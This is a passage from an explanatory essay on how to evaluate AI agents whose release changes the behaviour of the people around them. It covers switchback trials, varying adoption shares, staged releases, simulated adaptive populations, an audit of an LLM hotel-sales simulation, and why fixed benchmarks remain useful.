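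Longer periods also make the comparison less precise. Rain or a football match can raise demand for hours. This affects both policies about equally and mostly cancels out if they alternate every half hour, but it affects only one of them if each runs for a whole day. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend frequent switching when disturbances last a long time and carryover is weak, and longer periods, up to a day, when carryover is strong.

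Two checks can help a company choose. The first is to simulate the city three times with the same random events, once with the new policy always on, once with it always off, and once alternating, to see how long the alternating run takes to catch up with the others after a switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) does this for a ride-sharing service. The second is an A/A trial, which alternates between two identical policies and should find no difference. *Policy Evaluation for Temporal and/or Spatial Dependent Experiments* (2022) applies its method to several A/A trials from DiDi before using it for real comparisons. An A/A trial can reveal false alarms but not carryover, since two identical policies leave the same conditions behind.

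Neither check helps with responses that take weeks. Wen and colleagues treat each day as independent, partly because few people order rides between 1 and 5 in the morning. This assumption is reasonable for cars' positions but not for drivers' habits, which carry over between days and so affect the periods under both policies. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* rejects switchbacks for measuring effects on creators and people who post jobs, because these users' results take days to appear and their adaptation spills into later periods.

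### Varying the adoption share

City trials and switchbacks compare full adoption with none. An evaluator who also wants to know what happens in between, or who can't risk full adoption yet, can give the policy to different shares of people in different cities. On the two roads, where the routing agent sends every adopter down road B, such trials would find:

| Adoption share | Adopters' trip in minutes | Other drivers' average trip | Minutes saved, according to the trial |
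| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 52.5 | 61.5 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 61.6 | 59.7 | −1.9 |
| 50% | 76.0 | 56.8 | −19.2 |

Full adoption lengthens the average trip by 38.4 minutes, from 61.6 before the release to 100. None of the four trials gives that figure, and the first two have the wrong sign. But the effect can be calculated from two of them together. Adopters' trips lengthen by 4.8 minutes between 10% and 20% adoption, and if that rate continues, they reach 100 minutes at full adoption.

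The straight line is an assumption, which is correct here. It would be wrong if, for example, a regulator stepped in once the agent became common. Trials at several shares can show whether the line bends within the range they cover, but not beyond it. The design also requires using the relevant share for each city. If 10% of a city's drivers use the agent but make up half of the traffic at eight in the morning, the relevant share is much closer to 50%.

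### Releasing in stages

A staged release raises the adoption share in the same place over time. The developer gives the agent to 5% of users, predicts what will happen at 10%, raises the share, waits for the results to settle, and compares them with the prediction. A large error is a reason to stop. The developer also needs a comparison city that the agent hasn't reached, because the agent affects even the users who don't have it. On the two roads, for example, their trips get shorter as adoption grows.

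DiDi released its matching system fully in one large city in late December 2021. It compared the city with 36 others that still used the old policy, weighted so that their combined past results tracked the first city's. By this comparison, the system improved performance by about 5.3%, roughly four times the income gain in the earlier trial. The two figures are not really comparable, because the 5.3% is for an undisclosed mixture of measures in a single city, while the earlier figure is for income in five cities that used a limited version of the system. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* attributes the difference partly to switchbacks underestimating long-term effects, and says that seasonal changes may also have contributed.

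It is hard to tell when results have settled, because a slow decline can look like random variation for months. Releasing an agent in stages also depends on the developer being able to return to an earlier stage. If a rival has closed or people have forgotten how to do without the agent, withdrawing it won't restore the old conditions.

### Simulated populations that adapt

Live trials are slow, and nobody would run some of them, such as one that might crash a market. The alternative is to release the agent into a simulated population whose members change their behaviour in response to it. As with trading simulators, it is uncertain whether these reactions are realistic.

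Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the distribution of interactions in the test and μ is the rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a score. If D does not depend on the policy being tested, the evaluation is static, however many tasks it contains. In a *dynamic evaluation*, D becomes D_π because the other participants update their own policies in response to π. They set four requirements:

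- **Strategic adaptation.** The counterparts must adapt in pursuit of their goals, not at random. The evaluator has to choose what policies they can follow and how they update them, and check both against real behaviour.
- **A stated depth of reasoning.** The agent may model its counterparts, who model the agent, and so on. Any practical test has to stop somewhere.
- **A stated equilibrium concept.** The score describes the state the whole system is approaching, and different definitions of that state give different scores.
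- **Comparable scores.** Results must be comparable across runs, agents and populations. Otherwise each run is only a demonstration.

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that no current method meets all of these requirements. They consider several methods besides simulated populations, including tests with people who return for repeated sessions and with attackers who learn between attempts. For each, they ask whether the participants resemble those the agent would meet after release. A red team of ten specialists, for example, may not learn the same way as thousands of amateurs.

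The number of rounds of reaction a test needs depends on how strongly people respond. In the marketing example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable policy by −b/2, where b is the strength of the customers' reaction. If b is 0.2, the first three policies send 6, 5.4 and 5.46 messages. The third is very close to the stable 5.45, so a test with two rounds of reaction is enough. If b is 1.8, about a third of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. An evaluator can check whether a test has enough rounds by adding another and seeing whether the score changes.

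The requirement of an equilibrium concept should be flexible. Trivedi and colleagues say that the equilibrium keeps moving and that societies need not reach it, so an evaluator may have to report an average score over a stated period from a stated starting point. Strategic counterparts are also the wrong way to model some responses, such as drug resistance in bacteria. For congestion, a model of the road's capacity may matter more than a model of the drivers.

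### A benefit that came from the scaffold

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, September 2026) reports an audit of the researchers' own simulated market. A promising result largely disappeared under the audit. One language model played a hotel's sales agent, and another copy of it played a customer. The seller asked questions for two rounds and then offered a room with extras such as breakfast or late checkout. Each customer placed a hidden value on each extra, and each extra had a cost, so the researchers could calculate the total benefit, or *welfare*, of a deal. They took the deal's value to the customer, then subtracted its cost to the hotel and the value of the customer's best alternative. The price cancels out because it only moves money from one side to the other.

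Zhu and Chang tested whether two platform rules, or guardrails, would increase welfare. One blocked questions and answers about the customer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped the seller from making optional extras compulsory. Zhu and Chang compared 30 simulated customers with and without the rules, using three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

| Model size (parameters) | Welfare gain, original test | Welfare gain, same scaffold for both | 95% interval for the latter |
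| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The original test's guarded and unguarded markets differed in both their rules and their *scaffold*, the code that formats the models' messages and turns them into decisions. Without the rules, the seller had to offer a single bundle that the customer could only accept or reject. With them, the seller offered a basic room plus separate extras, and a program picked the best combination for the customer. Suppose a customer values a room at 120 and breakfast at 5, and the hotel wants 110 and 20. The customer rejects the bundle at 130 but takes the room if breakfast is optional, so the format alone produces a deal, whatever the rules about questions.

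Repeating the runs weakened the result further. The four customers with the largest gains for the 14-billion model had an average gain of 229. When Zhu and Chang ran each of them three more times with and without the rules, the average fell to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Such a fall was almost guaranteed because these customers were chosen for having the largest gains in a noisy set. The fall therefore doesn't show what the average customer gains, but it does show that a single conversation is weak evidence. About half of the variation in the repeated runs was between runs with identical settings, even though the researchers had set the models to vary little.

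They also tested whether the sellers were trying to make money. Average profit was 25.8 when the instructions stressed compliance, 57.5 with the standard "self-interested" instructions, and 33.8 when the instructions put more emphasis on profit. The test used three customers and two runs each, so it is weak evidence about how sellers respond, but it gives no reason to assume that a model told to maximise profit will do so.

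Finally, Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with simple programs whose behaviour they knew. Against a seller that maximised profit perfectly, the rules gave customers 44.0 more but cost the seller 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. Against a seller programmed to force worthless extras on customers, customers again gained 44.0 but the seller lost only 25.3, so welfare rose by 18.7. Anyone who measured only the customers' gain would have judged the rules equally good in both markets.

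Zhu and Chang turn these problems into four checks that a simulation should pass before anyone uses it to support a claim about policy:

1. The participants respond to their stated goals, for example by earning more when told to care more about profit.
2. The versions being compared differ only in the policy, with the same message formats and decision rules.
3. The effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs, and repeated runs of one customer do not count as new customers.
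4. The results report completed deals, each side's gain and total welfare together.

The original test fails the second check, so they call its conclusion invalid. The corrected test passes the second and fourth checks but leaves the others unresolved, so they call it inconclusive, which does not mean the rules are useless. The experiment used small models from one family and invented customers, most of whom had poor alternatives and would accept almost any deal. Its sellers did not adapt from one customer to the next. A simulation with sellers that adapt would need the same checks and additional ones, because a change in format could alter what the sellers learn as well as what they offer.

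### Can anyone predict the response?

Every method except direct measurement of full adoption depends on predicting how people will behave. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that such predictions can work, for the reasons given earlier (novelty, people's reactions to the prediction, and the number of actors). They also question whether more capable AI will solve the problem, because decades of increasingly sophisticated models have failed to predict financial markets. They add that when an agent models opponents who are also modeling it, the modeling must stop at some level, and everything beyond that level is again treated as fixed.

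The comparison with financial markets supports less than it seems to. Traders can use the square-root law to estimate fairly well how far their own purchase will move a share's price today, even though nobody can reliably forecast the price next year. An evaluator similarly needs to predict the difference that one policy makes.

A simple structural model, meaning one that represents how the market works, can make a misleading trial useful. In the ride-hailing example, the trial overstated the booking assistant's effect but correctly showed that 75% of riders with the assistant request a trip. An analyst who also knows that there are 80 cars can calculate that 150 requests would compete for them at full adoption, and that the assistant would add no rides. *Experimental Design for Matching* mentions a more general approach by Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu, which combines local experiments with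 a model of a market's equilibrium.

More requests could also attract more drivers. If the number of cars grew in proportion to requests, 60% of riders would get a ride. So the true effect is between zero and 20 percentage points, as long as riders behave as they did in the trial and the number of cars grows no faster than requests. The company can calculate this range without forecasting what each driver will do, and it may be enough for a decision. For example, if the assistant is worth its cost only when it adds 25 points, the company can reject it now.

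The strongest objection is still that the release would create a new situation, in which the assumptions behind the range may not hold. Riders who repeatedly fail to get a car might stop opening the app, which would make the effect negative. A one-hour trial provides no evidence about whether they would. A staged release would provide some, because the company could observe part of the new situation at each stage, but only after it had begun to create that situation.

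Reactions to a prediction matter less when the prediction is private. Drivers who never see a developer's internal forecast can still respond to the policy the developer chooses because of it, so the forecast should include that response. The number of actors is not an obstacle in this example, because the calculation needed only the total number of requests and cars. But in a negotiation between a few governments or firms, individual details may matter a great deal, and a small trial may be impossible.

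Trivedi and colleagues concede part of this when they describe responses as uncertain in detail but "predictable in kind". A developer who knows only that rivals will probably cut prices can still test the agent against small and large cuts. If the agent does well in both tests, the exact response hardly matters.

### What fixed benchmarks still do better

When an agent's score falls in a market that responds, the agent may have become worse, its rivals may have become better, or more people may be using it. A fixed test helps separate the first cause from the other two. On the two roads, adopters' trips lengthen from 56.8 to 61.6 minutes as adoption rises from 10% to 20%, although the agent is the same. A test on the same old log would give the agent the same score at both adoption levels, which would show that it had not become worse.

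Fixed tests also let different groups compare results. Rawat credits benchmarks in reinforcement learning with coordinating research, making comparisons reproducible and exposing failures that lead to new theory, but notes that they are only stylised versions of real use. Small details of the code can decide whether a reinforcement learning algorithm works at all, so a shared test is often the only way to find out which change helped. Developers can also run fixed tests after every update, which would be impractical with a two-week switchback.

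Even researchers who want more realistic tests rely on fixed ones. Kim and colleagues, who simulated AI systems competing for users, say that market share and retention should complement accuracy measures, not replace them, because answer quality influences whether users stay. Their simulation also relied on a fixed benchmark to grade the answers. Similarly, the calculation for the booking assistant needed a reliable figure for how many riders the assistant prompts to request a trip. A disappointing result in a simulated market is very hard to interpret if the agent's basic abilities are unknown.

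A benchmark can include some adaptation and still be repeatable if it fixes how the counterparts learn instead of what they do. Its designers would publish the simulated drivers' starting habits, the rule for how those habits change, and the random numbers to use. Every routing agent would then face the same population, which would react differently to each agent but identically whenever somebody repeated the test with the same agent. However, developers might tune their agents to those particular drivers, and the agents might then do worse with others, as trained pricing algorithms did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Drawing a new population for each test would reduce that danger but make scores noisier and harder to compare from year to year.
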